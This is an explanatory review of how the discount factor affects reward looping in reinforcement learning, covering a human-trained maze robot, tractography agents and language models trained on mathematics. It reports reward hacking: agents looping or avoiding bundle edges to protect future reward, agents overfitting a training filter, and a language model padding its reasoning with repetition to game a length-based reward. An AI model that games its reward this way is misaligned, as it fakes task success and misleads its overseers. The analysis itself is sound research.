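In the second experiment, people trained the agent live at the discount factor being tested. Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and asked them to teach a small robot to find water as fast as possible, rewarding it however they chose. The robot moved through a 30-square maze, one step every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route took 19 steps. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. Five perfect runs take 95 steps, so the limit left plenty of room for mistakes.

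The agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between steps, so it behaved almost optimally for its current reward model. When the trainer's feedback changed that model, the agent lagged by a few steps at most. Agents at higher discount factors are therefore unlikely to have failed only because their problem was harder to solve, a common confound in comparisons of discount factors.

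Knox and Stone randomly assigned ten people to each of five discount factors and kept data from 42 of the 50. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their earlier conference paper on the same two experiments, they removed three people for giving too little feedback and lost the other five people's data to typing mistakes and faulty logs.

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal all five times | p-value against γ = 0 |
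|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | – | – |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if γ had no effect. Knox and Stone show the success rates in a chart. The counts here are inferred from the p-values and group sizes, which only one set of counts fits. There is no test for 0.99.)

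Task performance got steadily worse as the discount factor (γ) increased. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is convincing despite the small groups, because the p-value would still be about 0.01 even if the three people missing from the γ = 1 group had all succeeded. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 is less certain. Its p-value is 0.0325, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a value below about 0.017.

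There is no good evidence that γ = 0 is better than γ = 0.7. One of the eight agents failed at 0.7, and with groups this small, four would have had to fail for the p-value to drop below 0.05. The conference paper predicted that γ = 0 would generally be best, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that lower values work better than values near 1. At γ = 0.7, the effective horizon is about three steps, far shorter than the route. The agents still reached the water because their trainers could reward them along the way.

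To see whether loops were responsible, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's final reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3 per cent. (A preview of the results in the same article gives 86.6 per cent, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of models out of 42.)

Of the seven models without a positive circuit, one came from the γ = 0.7 group and two came from each of the groups at 0.9, 0.99 and 1. All ten models in the γ = 0 group therefore contained a circuit that an agent maximising its return at γ = 1 would have preferred to finishing. The trainers had created these circuits unintentionally. Yet all ten myopic agents in that group reached the goal five times, which is probably the best evidence in the experiment that a lower discount factor can stop looping.

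### Trainers punish more when praise stops working

Trainers also tended to give less praise relative to punishment at higher discount factors. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more praise than punishment. At 0.7, five of the eight did, while two gave more punishment and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise. Across all 42 trainers, the correlation between the discount factor and the ratio of praise to punishment was −0.54.

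Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that reached it. Praise may have kept the unsuccessful agents away from the goal, which would explain why their ratios were higher even though trainers would normally be expected to praise successful agents more. The highest ratio at which an agent still reached the goal fell as γ rose, so trainers had to give less praise relative to punishment when the agent weighted the future more heavily.

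Knox and Stone suggest that a higher discount factor removes generous trainers from the successful group, because their agents loop, and also pushes trainers to change their feedback. The first effect can't explain the correlation across all 42 trainers, because that group includes the unsuccessful ones and Knox and Stone assigned the discount factors at random. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group described adapting deliberately, writing that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But some of the extra punishment may just be a natural reaction to an agent that keeps misbehaving.

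Half of the trainers who adapted by punishing more than they praised still left a positive circuit in the reward model. The trainers who left none had all given roughly eight or more punishments for every five instances of praise. Few people would choose to teach that way, and it would be easy to get wrong.

Ho and colleagues found less evidence that trainers adapted. In three studies with 180 people each, trainers taught a virtual dog or child that actually learned from their feedback. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as information about which actions were correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers often stayed there collecting praise instead of going into the house. Their trainers did not reduce the reward for steps before the goal any more than other trainers did. In the first study, trainers gave slightly more of this reward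 to the learners that planned ahead, even though those learners were especially good at exploiting it.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared all praise with all punishment. A trainer could keep praising correct steps as before and still punish more overall because the agent made more wrong moves. The dog sessions were also shorter, lasting at most 100 steps compared with 300 for the robot, so the trainer had less time to work out what was wrong.

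People do reduce their praise once a learner seems to have mastered the task. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, the dog followed a script that improved from day to day whatever the trainer did, then walked a six-step loop on a later day. After two perfect days, the loop still earned an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days in a longer version, it earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. But this reduction in praise doesn't help with an agent that is already looping, because that agent never has a perfect day.

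### Would a less capable agent loop less?

Near-optimal planning in the grid world makes the effect of γ easy to see, but it may also make it larger than in ordinary training. Most learning algorithms update their estimates mainly for states near the agent, and in large tasks they never get close to the best policy. Knox and Stone later compared their planner with a weaker one that also updates mainly nearby states, using γ = 0.99 and the same maze with an added trap that also ended the episode. Agents using the weaker planner were more likely to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.0365, with 14 trainers against 16). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less able to find the positive circuits.

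Ho and colleagues similarly found that, among learners that maximised reward, the better ones tended to be harder to train. The weaker ones often settled on a policy that happened to include the goal and missed the loop that would have earned more reward. So an agent with a high discount factor may seem safe only because it hasn't learned enough yet. The mountain car agents, which did well at first and then collapsed, fit this explanation.

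Both results come from small tasks, and Knox and Stone warn that different keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might change their own findings. In these mazes and boards, an agent can also easily turn round and repeat a rewarded step. In a task where it could not go back, praise could not create a positive circuit.

### Discount factors before and after the experiments

Designers were already using lower discount factors with human trainers. Knox and Stone say γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward, but in earlier systems that learned from people they found values of 0 (TAMER), 0.7, 0.75 (twice), 0.9 (twice) and 0.99. They got some of these values by emailing the researchers, and nobody seems to have pointed out the pattern before.

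Even the 0.99 discounted future rewards heavily, because the system it came from, which controlled an artificial arm, took a step every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was 200 steps away, so its weight was only about 0.13. For the robot in the maze, which took a step every 0.8 seconds, the same rate of discounting per second would mean a γ of about 0.2. Comparing discount factors between systems is therefore misleading unless their steps last about the same time.

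This pattern is consistent with the positive-circuits explanation but is weak evidence for it, because designers may have chosen lower values for other reasons, such as faster or simpler learning. Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. Treating the task as continuing made training at γ = 0.99 successful in the same maze.

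Researchers have since used both kinds of agent. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario, and treated their feedback as immediate reward. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) changes TAMER so that the agent maximises accumulated human reward. Neither study repeats the comparison of discount factors, so the evidence from live trainers still comes mainly from the 42 people in the maze experiment.

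A later simulation shows that the myopic agents' success depended heavily on the kind of feedback they received. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares TAMER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that accounts for future reward, on a ten-by-ten board where a program supplies the feedback. When the feedback was the task's ordinary reward, Q-learning did well and TAMER did badly. TAMER relies on the trainer to consider each action's long-term effects before pressing a key. In the maze, the trainers could see where the water was and judge whether each step helped the agent get there, so the agent could reach it without looking ahead.

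## What do the brain-imaging experiments show?

Knox and Stone compared discount factors deliberately, but a team at the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec came to the question by accident while training agents to trace nerve fibres through brain scans. Their search for the best settings kept selecting unusually low discount factors. They suggested that a lower discount factor might stop the agents from looping, but they didn't test this directly.

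### Tracing nerve fibres one step at a time

The brain's white matter consists mostly of long nerve fibres that connect regions of grey matter. Tractography reconstructs the routes of these fibres from a diffusion MRI scan, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a fibre than across it, so the scan gives an estimate of the fibre directions in each small cube, or voxel. Surgeons use the resulting maps to plan operations. According to *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (Levesque, Théberge and colleagues, 2025), tractography is the only reliable non-invasive way to model these pathways.

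A conventional program starts at one point, takes a short step along the local fibre direction, looks up the direction at the new point and repeats. This often goes wrong where bundles of fibres cross or fan out, because several directions fit the scan equally well and the program has no information about where each one leads.

A program could instead learn from examples of correct paths, but these are scarce, and experts often disagree about them. In *Track-To-Learn* (2021), Théberge, Desrosiers and colleagues therefore turned tractography into a reinforcement-learning task that needs no example paths. At each step, the agent receives the scan signal at the tip of its path, information on whether that point lies in white matter, and its last four steps. It then chooses a direction, and the program extends the path a fixed distance in that direction.

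The reward for a step is the product of two cosines:

reward = |cos a| × cos b

Here a is the angle between the new step and the nearest local fibre direction, and b is the angle between the new step and the previous one. A step straight ahead along a fibre gets a reward of 1. The first factor uses an absolute value because the scan shows the line along which a fibre runs but not which way the agent should follow it, so following a fibre backwards gets the same reward as following it forwards.

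Each path is one episode, which ends when the path leaves the white matter, turns too sharply in a single step, becomes too long, or has turned too far in total. The rule on total turning limits looping somewhat, though the team still describes looping as a problem. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* (2026) still uses the same reward, with a maximum length of 200 mm and a maximum turn of 30° or 60° per step.

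### Why an agent might turn back

A real fibre ends in grey matter, so a good path should end there too. But the episode ends when the agent reaches grey matter, and it then earns no more reward. With steps of 0.75 mm, an agent that correctly traces a 60 mm fibre takes 80 steps and earns at most 80 points. An agent that stays in the white matter until its path is 200 mm long can earn more than three times as much.

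The 2021 report presented this incentive as an advantage. Older programs needed special rules to keep them from stopping too early, in the middle of the white matter, and Théberge and colleagues noted that their agents needed no such rules. But the reward doesn't distinguish between stopping too early and stopping in the right place.

Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, trained about 7,400 models to find out which parts of the method matter. The agents with the highest return did not always trace the best paths. The researchers attributed this to the reward per step, which favours longer paths whether or not they are anatomically plausible. The agents' paths also stayed in the middle of the bundles and left the edges of the white matter nearly empty. The researchers attributed this to the risk that an agent near the edge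 will step out and lose its future reward.

Looping would be a more extreme way to protect future reward. Near the end of a fibre, the agent makes a U-turn and follows the bundle back. It earns less while turning, because its steps don't line up with the fibres, but it earns full reward again afterwards. Théberge and colleagues suggest that a lower discount factor may deter the agent from looping, because the later reward would carry too little weight to make up for the temporary loss. They don't report how many paths looped at any discount factor.

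### What the U-turn costs

With this formula, a permitted turn never earns a negative reward, because the first factor can't fall below 0 and the second stays positive as long as each turn is less than 90°. With a limit of 30° per step, the second factor stays above 0.86. The reward is negative only when an agent tries to double back in one step. This probably explains why, in one of the team's experiments, agents that couldn't see their previous steps finished training with a negative average reward.

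So the "hit" is a smaller gain, which weakens the conjecture. If the agent only had to choose between stopping for no reward and turning for a small one, it would turn at every discount factor above 0. A lower discount factor can deter the turn only because turning also makes the agent give up its last fully rewarded steps before the grey matter.

Suppose that turning takes three steps with almost no reward and then gives a reward of 1 per step for a long time. The return from turning is γ³/(1−γ). If the agent has one rewarded step left before the episode ends, the return from going straight on is 1, and turning is better when γ is above about 0.68. If it has five such steps left, the return from going straight on is (1−γ⁵)/(1−γ), and turning is better only when γ is above about 0.84.

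At γ = 0.75, the agent therefore does best to carry on when it is five steps from the grey matter, but to turn when it is one step away. The lower discount factor delays the loop but doesn't prevent it. At γ = 0.5, the agent does best to carry on in both cases, and it finishes the path.

A calculation with the actual angles gives a similar threshold. With a limit of 30° per step, a U-turn takes at least six steps. On a straight fibre, the agent earns 0.75, 0.43, 0, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.87 during the sharpest permitted turn, and 1 for each later step. The turn carries the path forward by about 1 mm before it comes back, so with steps of 0.75 mm the agent must start turning while at least two ordinary steps remain. At that point, turning gives a higher discounted return than going straight when γ is above about 0.66. The turn also needs almost 3 mm of space to the side, which a thin bundle may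 not have, so looping may be impossible on some fibres.

These thresholds assume an agent that plans perfectly and can follow the bundle back a long way. Even so, if the conjecture is right that looping is the reason to lower the discount factor, they imply that 0.5 should help a lot and 0.75 or 0.85 much less.

### The discount factors that won

Théberge and colleagues tested nine learning algorithms on two artificial scans with known answers. FiberCup is a small test object with seven bundles, and ISMRM2015 imitates a human brain and has 25 bundles. For each algorithm and scan, they tried discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 with various learning rates and other settings. They kept the combination with the highest valid-connection rate, the percentage of paths that join two regions that should be joined.

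Three of the experiments covered all nine algorithms. In the first, paths started inside the white matter. The agent traced one half of the path, retraced it, and then continued in the other direction. In the second, paths started at the border with the grey matter, so the agent could trace each one in a single run. The third was like the first but without the retracing. The table shows how often each discount factor performed best.

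| Discount factor γ | Start in white matter | Start at the border | No retracing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 15 of the 18 winning discount factors were 0.85 or lower, and 10 were 0.5, the lowest value tested. Across all three experiments, 47 of 54 were 0.85 or lower, and none were 0.99. If the discount factor had made no difference, about half of the winners would have been 0.85 or lower, and about nine would have been 0.99. The winners aren't independent, since they come from the same two scans, but a pattern this strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

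A discount factor of 0.5 is also an unusual result, since Théberge and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the standard range in reinforcement learning. With steps of 0.75 mm, a discount factor of 0.5 gives an effective horizon of 1.5 mm, which is less than the width of one voxel in either scan. At 0.99 the horizon is 75 mm, about the length of a whole path.

But the search provides little evidence about looping, because it selected for valid connections. A path that turns back will usually fail to make a valid connection, but so will one that takes the wrong branch at a crossing or stops halfway. The team also discarded paths longer than 200 mm before scoring, so the scores may leave out some of the longest loops. A direct test of the conjecture would vary γ while keeping the algorithm and all other settings fixed, and count the paths that turn back on themselves.

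The paper also doesn't show how much better the best settings were than the rest. For one of the algorithms, the search compared 180 combinations of settings, but the paper gives scores only for the best. An agent with γ = 0.99 might have scored almost as well or failed completely. Because the best value was so often 0.5, the lowest tested, an even lower value might have done better. The team did not try a fully myopic agent.

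A discount factor of 0.5 was not enough for success. With that value on FiberCup, SAC Auto (a version of Soft Actor-Critic that adjusts how much it explores) reached 75 per cent valid connections, while A2C, an older algorithm, reached only 24 per cent.

Compared with the thresholds above, the results only partly fit the conjecture. The conjecture predicts the 26 wins for 0.5, but the 21 wins for 0.75 and 0.85 are harder to explain, because an agent that planned well would still turn back at those values when it came close enough to the grey matter. Those 21 wins don't refute the conjecture, since real agents plan imperfectly and might sometimes postpone a turn until it is too late to succeed. But they suggest that lower discount factors also help for some other reason.

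### The opposite result from 2021

Théberge and colleagues write that their 2021 study had instead suggested that a higher discount factor generally led to more valid connections. They say the results might differ because the earlier study tried no value below 0.85, chose its settings with a different search method, and compared discount factors for only one algorithm, TD3.

The 2023 results conflict with the 2021 trend less than they appear to. The first 2023 experiment roughly repeats the 2021 procedure, and in it TD3 did best with γ = 0.9 on one scan and 0.85 on the other, which are among the higher winning values in the table. In the other two experiments, TD3's best value was 0.5 three times and 0.75 once. The 2021 trend may therefore hold only for this algorithm in this set-up.

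On FiberCup, each step in the 2023 study was also a third as long as in 2021, so a γ of 0.85 in 2021 discounted a reward 10 mm away as much as a γ of 0.95 did in 2023. Over the same distance, nearly all of the range that worked best in 2023 discounted rewards more heavily than any value the team had tried on this scan before, so the earlier study couldn't have discovered that very short horizons work well.

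Training time may matter too. The 2021 agents trained for 80 to 150 episodes and the 2023 agents for 1,000, where the team uses "episode" to mean a batch of thousands of paths. If looping takes time to learn, as it did for the mountain car, then a higher discount factor might look good early in training and bad later. Théberge and colleagues don't report how the best discount factor changed during training.

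### Other reasons to prefer a lower discount factor

A lower discount factor can make learning easier even if no agent loops. Many of these algorithms contain a critic, a neural network that predicts the return, which helps distinguish good actions from bad ones. With γ = 0.5, the return from this reward cannot exceed 2 and depends almost entirely on the next few steps. With γ = 0.99, a path of 200 mm can have a return of about 93, and the critic has to predict much further ahead.

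The team's discussion supports this explanation. When they added bonuses to the reward, larger bonuses made the critics' predictions less accurate, which they think harmed the agents' learning. They made this point only about bonuses, but raising the discount factor γ also makes returns larger and could have the same effect.

Earning the reward may also need little foresight. The agent is already rewarded for following the local fibre direction and avoiding sharp turns, as conventional programs do. An agent with a short horizon does roughly this, perhaps planning a little for the next bend. The myopic agents in the maze succeeded in a similar way, because their trainers rewarded each good step.

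The nearly empty edges of the white matter suggest that agents may avoid the edges to protect their future reward. If so, an agent with a higher discount factor should keep further away, because it has more to protect. A fibre can only reach grey matter by crossing an edge, so a lower discount factor might help by making agents less reluctant to leave, including agents that would never have made a U-turn. This is close to the conjecture about looping, since both behaviours come from the incentive to prolong the episode, but looping would produce U-turns, while avoiding the edges would produce paths that drift along the border or end in the wrong place.

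The published scores don't separate these explanations. More than one may be true.

### Bonuses for length and for arriving

Théberge and colleagues also changed the reward, using SAC Auto throughout. They first added a bonus that grew with the length of the path, hoping to produce fewer broken paths (paths that end before reaching grey matter).

Small length bonuses had mixed effects, and large ones did harm. On the brain scan, the valid-connection rate fell from 74 per cent without a bonus to 65 per cent with a bonus of 1 and 51 per cent with a bonus of 5. These bonus sizes are per step for a path of maximum length, and shorter paths get proportionally less. The agent with the bonus of 5 collected a lot of reward, as expected.

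That combination of high reward and poor task performance looks like reward hacking, and it occurred with γ = 0.5. A lower discount factor might not have helped, because the bonus also rewards the steps of a U-turn. Halfway to the maximum length, a bonus of 5 adds 2.5 to the reward for every step. The agent then loses relatively little by turning, and turning beats taking one last step whenever γ is above about 0.28, compared with 0.68 without the bonus. Théberge and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the larger rewards made the critics less accurate. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right, since most of the additional bad paths connected the wrong regions, which could result from looping or from simple mistakes.

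The researchers then added a bonus for reaching grey matter, hoping to reduce broken or looping paths. This addresses the incentive more directly because the agent now gains something when its episode ends. The table shows the results and the thresholds for a three-step turn when one ordinary step remains.

| Grey-matter bonus | Turning is better above | Best γ, FiberCup / brain scan | Valid connections, FiberCup / brain scan |
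|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 75% / 74% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 78% / 75% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.9 / 0.75 | 77% / 78% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 43% / 64% |

With a bonus of 10, the valid-connection rate on the brain scan rose by about four percentage points, and the share of paths that connected nothing fell from 2.7 to 1.5 per cent. But the agents covered slightly less of the true bundles, and their valid-connection rate fell by about three points on a mirrored version of FiberCup, which they had not trained on. Théberge and colleagues recommend considering a small bonus of this kind.

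The best discount factor rose with the bonus. One possible explanation is that a larger bonus for finishing lets an agent look further ahead before a U-turn becomes attractive, which raises the threshold. All the best values lie below their thresholds. But an agent also needs a higher discount factor for a distant bonus to affect its choices. A bonus of 10 that is twenty steps away is worth 0.00001 at γ = 0.5 and 1.2 at γ = 0.9. This effect alone would probably have led the search to higher values.

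The agents given a bonus of 100 earned the least reward of any in the experiment, even with the bonus included, so their failure at the task wasn't reward hacking. Théberge and colleagues suspect that a rare, sudden jump in reward disrupted the critics' value estimates. A designer can't simply make the bonus for finishing as large as the arithmetic requires.

### Rewarding the whole path

Any bonus for reaching grey matter can also reward an agent for reaching the wrong grey matter. The team's next system, described in *TractOracle* (Théberge, Descoteaux and Jodoin, 2024), evaluates the entire path. The team trained a neural network, the oracle, on paths that existing tools had labelled as correct or incorrect. The oracle gives each path a plausibility score between 0 and 1 based on its shape.

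The agent still earns the old reward at each step, and it gets 10 more if the oracle gives the finished path a score of at least 0.5. After the first 20 steps, the program also ends the episode if the oracle's score for the path drops below 0.5.

On the artificial brain scan, the valid-connection rate rose from 66 per cent for Track-to-Learn to 88 per cent for the new system, and the share of paths that connected the wrong regions fell from 34 to 12 per cent. The new system covered slightly less of the true bundles, 48 per cent compared with 54. On real scans, a separate tool matched 25 million of the new system's paths to known bundles, compared with 9 million for Track-to-Learn from the same number of starting points.

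These agents had a discount factor of 0.95. Levesque and colleagues list 0.75 for the Track-to-Learn agents they used for comparison, and the scores they report for those agents match the ones in the 2024 paper. The much better system therefore had the higher discount factor.

We can't tell whether the higher discount factor caused the improvement, because the new agents also had a different reward and a new stopping rule, and could see their last 100 steps instead of 4. Any of these changes could have helped, and Théberge and colleagues don't report testing the system with another discount factor. Still, agents can do well at this task with a horizon of 20 steps, so the lower discount factors that worked best in 2023 aren't necessary in general. They may have been best only for a reward that gave agents no reason to finish.

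The stopping rule probably matters more for looping than the bonus does. At γ = 0.95, the simplified U-turn is worth about 17 if the agent can follow the bundle back indefinitely, while one last step and the bonus together are worth 11. The bonus alone would therefore not remove the incentive to turn. But if the oracle classifies the turn as implausible and ends the path within about 20 steps of the agent completing the turn, it is no longer worthwhile. The team didn't test the bonus and the stopping rule separately, so this comparison rests only on these calculations.

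### Longer training at a higher discount factor

If agents need time to discover a loop, longer training should reveal it. Levesque and colleagues trained some agents for 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000, partly to see whether reward hacking would appear, while keeping the oracle and the discount factor of 0.95. They used the same discount factor with several learning algorithms and on both artificial and real scans.

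There is no reported sign of reward hacking in the brain-imaging experiments. On the artificial brain scan, the SAC agents' valid-connection rate rose from 88 to 91 per cent. This is the best evidence in tractography that a higher discount factor can be safe with a suitable reward, though it again comes from overall scores, not a count of loops.

After the longer training, the agents' paths were more often correct, but their coverage of the true bundles fell from 48 to 35 per cent, so they left out more of the brain's wiring. Levesque and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to avoid the edges of bundles, where a wrong turn can end the path and forfeit later reward. If so, the agents were still protecting their future reward by giving up coverage that the designers wanted. The team could test fairly easily whether a lower discount factor would bring back the edges.

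Agents can also learn to exploit the oracle that judges their paths. Levesque and colleagues noticed that the oracle had learned from the paths of conventional programs, which look different from those of a trained agent. They tried retraining it while the agent trained, using an existing filtering program to label the agent's new paths. In most of their experiments this worked well, even when judged by filters not used in training. But on one set of real scans, the number of paths that passed the training filter rose slightly, from 24.4 to 24.9 million, while the number that a different filter recognised fell from 29.8 to 13.6 million. The agents had adapted to the training filter, and the discount factor can't explain the change because it was 0.95 before and after.

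## Does the discount factor matter when language models can lengthen their own output?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token can count as a step and the whole response as an episode, which ends when the model writes a stop marker or reaches its length limit. When a model acts as an agent that runs commands or uses software, a step is usually one turn, made up of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. In both cases, the model has a lot of control over when the episode ends. If its reward grows with the number of steps, it can collect more by repeating itself, much as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling the lagoon.

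### Most language models have no loop to exploit

The parallel doesn't hold for the most common kind of training, where the model gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Extra tokens add no reward, so there is no positive circuit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the return then doesn't depend on response length when γ = 1, and shrinks with length when γ is lower. Discounting therefore favours finishing early, as it does for the maze robot. At γ = 0.999, a right answer 1,000 tokens away is worth 0.37, and one 10,000 tokens away is worth 0.00005.

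Penalties reverse this effect. Suppose a wrong answer earns a reward of −1 and the model can't find the right one. With γ below 1, the discounted penalty shrinks the longer the model delays answering, so the model does best to keep writing. A lower discount factor encourages rambling for the same reason it kept the robot in the corridor from setting out.

Responses can also grow when the reward does not depend on length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for each right answer and γ = 1. Both models wrote longer and longer chains of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer. Eventually many responses ran past the limit of about 16,000 tokens for prompt and response together, and accuracy fell. More thinking often helps with hard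 problems, which may be why the models began to write longer responses. A long response therefore does not by itself show that a model has found a loop.

### A reward that depended on length

To control this growth, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on the length of the response. It still arrived only once, at the end, but its size followed a cosine curve:

reward = b + ½(a − b)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

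Here L is the length of the response and L_max is the limit, 14,336 tokens. The reward starts at a for a response of length zero and moves smoothly to b near the limit. For right answers, a was 2 and b was 1, so shorter solutions earned more. For wrong answers, a was −10 and b was 0, so longer ones were penalized less. Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to reason for longer before stopping when it had trouble solving a problem. A response that hit the limit got −10.

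| Length of response | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.5 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.5 | −5 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.5 |
| 14,336 tokens (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

At first this worked well. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned from a stronger model's long reasoning, kept its responses within the limit and became more accurate than with the simple reward. But the table also shows that a model can game the formula. If it can't solve a problem, it can raise its reward from −8.5 to −1.5 by writing another 7,000 tokens of anything, as long as it stops before the limit.

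With enough training, the model made its chains of thought longer on hard questions by repeating itself, instead of learning to solve them. It used the word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that it was trying another approach, less often. They also noticed that the pressure to write more was greatest when accuracy was low, because the reward formula for wrong answers then applied to most responses.

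This is the closest counterpart in language models to the looping boat and bicycle. The difference is that the boat earned points on every lap, while the language model received a single reward at the end that grew with the number of loops.

With this reward, that difference means a lower discount factor should worsen the repetition the model showed at γ = 1. Suppose a model has written 3,584 tokens and could stop now for a reward of −8.5. If it pads its response to 10,752 tokens, the later −1.5 counts in full at γ = 1, but as only about −0.001 at γ = 0.999. Padding is already the better choice at γ = 1, and discounting increases its advantage. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for hitting the limit, so the model has less reason to stop in time.

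Yeo and colleagues also tried rewarding length directly. A correct answer received 0 at zero length and up to 10 near the length limit, while a wrong answer received 0. Responses became much longer despite a penalty for repetition, and the model did worse on some tests because it often failed to stop before the limit.

### A separate discount factor for each reward

The repetition penalty applies to individual tokens. A program checks each run of 40 tokens in the response, and if the same run has occurred before, every token in it gets −0.05. On the cosine curve, one more token of padding raises the final reward by at most 0.0011, so the penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times the most it can add to the reward.

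With the repetition penalty, the model wrote shorter chains of thought and scored better on the tests. Yeo and colleagues found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than subtracting a single penalty from the reward for the whole response. They suspected that a lower discount factor would help for a similar reason. At γ = 1, every token is penalised in full for all the repetition that comes after it, even if the token is in a sound first line written 5,000 tokens earlier. At γ = 0.99, a token 100 steps before a repeated one receives 37 per cent of the penalty, and a token 1,000 steps before receives almost none.

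But the same discount factor would ruin the reward for a right answer, since the early reasoning that led to it would get almost no credit. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed the training formula to give each reward its own discount factor:

A_t = Σ_l Σ_m (γ_m)^l · r_m,t+l − V(s_t)

The index m runs over the kinds of reward, and r_m,t+l is the reward of kind m that arrives l tokens after token t. V(s_t) is the return that a critic network predicted at token t. The advantage, A_t, measures how much the actual return exceeded that prediction, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

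The experiment compared six combinations of discount factors on Llama-3.1-8B, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. MATH-500 resembles the training problems, AIME is a harder mathematics competition, TheoremQA covers science and engineering, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
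|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the repetition penalty effectively, while the correctness reward needs a higher one. Their claim about the correctness reward is much better supported. When they kept the discount factor for repetition fixed, reducing the one for correctness from 1 to 0.999 lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.5 points on every test, and at 0.99 the model performed worse than it had before the training.

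Discounting the repetition penalty brings small gains that depend on the discount factor. Compared with 1, a discount factor of 0.999 gave better scores on three of the four tests, and 0.99 on only one. The differences are mostly one or two points, and there is no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs. The comparison also reports accuracy but not the amount of repetition at each discount factor, so it doesn't directly show that a lower one made the model repeat itself less.

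A repetition penalty may be too weak if its discount factor is too low. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a long stretch of repetition, discounted to the token where it starts, is at most 0.05/(1−0.99) = 5. A model that would otherwise give a wrong answer after 3,584 tokens could still gain by repeating itself until it reaches 10,752 tokens, because its total reward would be −1.5 − 5 = −6.5 instead of −8.5. At γ = 0.999, the penalty for the same stretch is about 50, so the model would no longer gain by repeating itself. This fits the finding that 0.999 did better than 0.99 on all four tests, though the gap on MATH-500 is tiny.

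### Giving up too early

When Yeo and colleagues lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model unexpectedly wrote "alternatively" more often, because it dropped any approach that didn't quickly lead to an answer. In an excerpt from the run at 0.99, the model tries to solve an equation, proposes a method, drops it after a sentence or two because it "seems complicated", and looks for another.

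The model may have come to undervalue the intermediate steps. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A useful step 1,000 tokens before the answer gets 0.004 per cent of the credit it would get without discounting, so training hardly reinforces it.

The model that repeated itself used "alternatively" less often because it tried too few approaches, while the short-sighted model used it more often because it tried too many and finished none of them. A designer who tracked only this count might think the short-sighted model had fixed the repetition problem, when it had a different fault.

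### Does a score for every step invite more steps?

Some designers give a process reward, which scores each intermediate step of the reasoning. The scores usually come from a second model trained to judge whether a step is correct. The standard return adds up these scores, so a response with more good steps has a higher return, even if the extra steps are unnecessary.

Suppose each acceptable step gets a reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 1, five steps give a return of 2.5 and fifty steps give 25. With a discount factor of 0.8, five steps give 1.7 and fifty give 2.5. The lower discount factor removes most of the gain from padding, but the longer response still has the higher return. If there is also a reward for the final answer, a discount factor of 0.8 shrinks its value to almost nothing at the start of a fifty-step solution.

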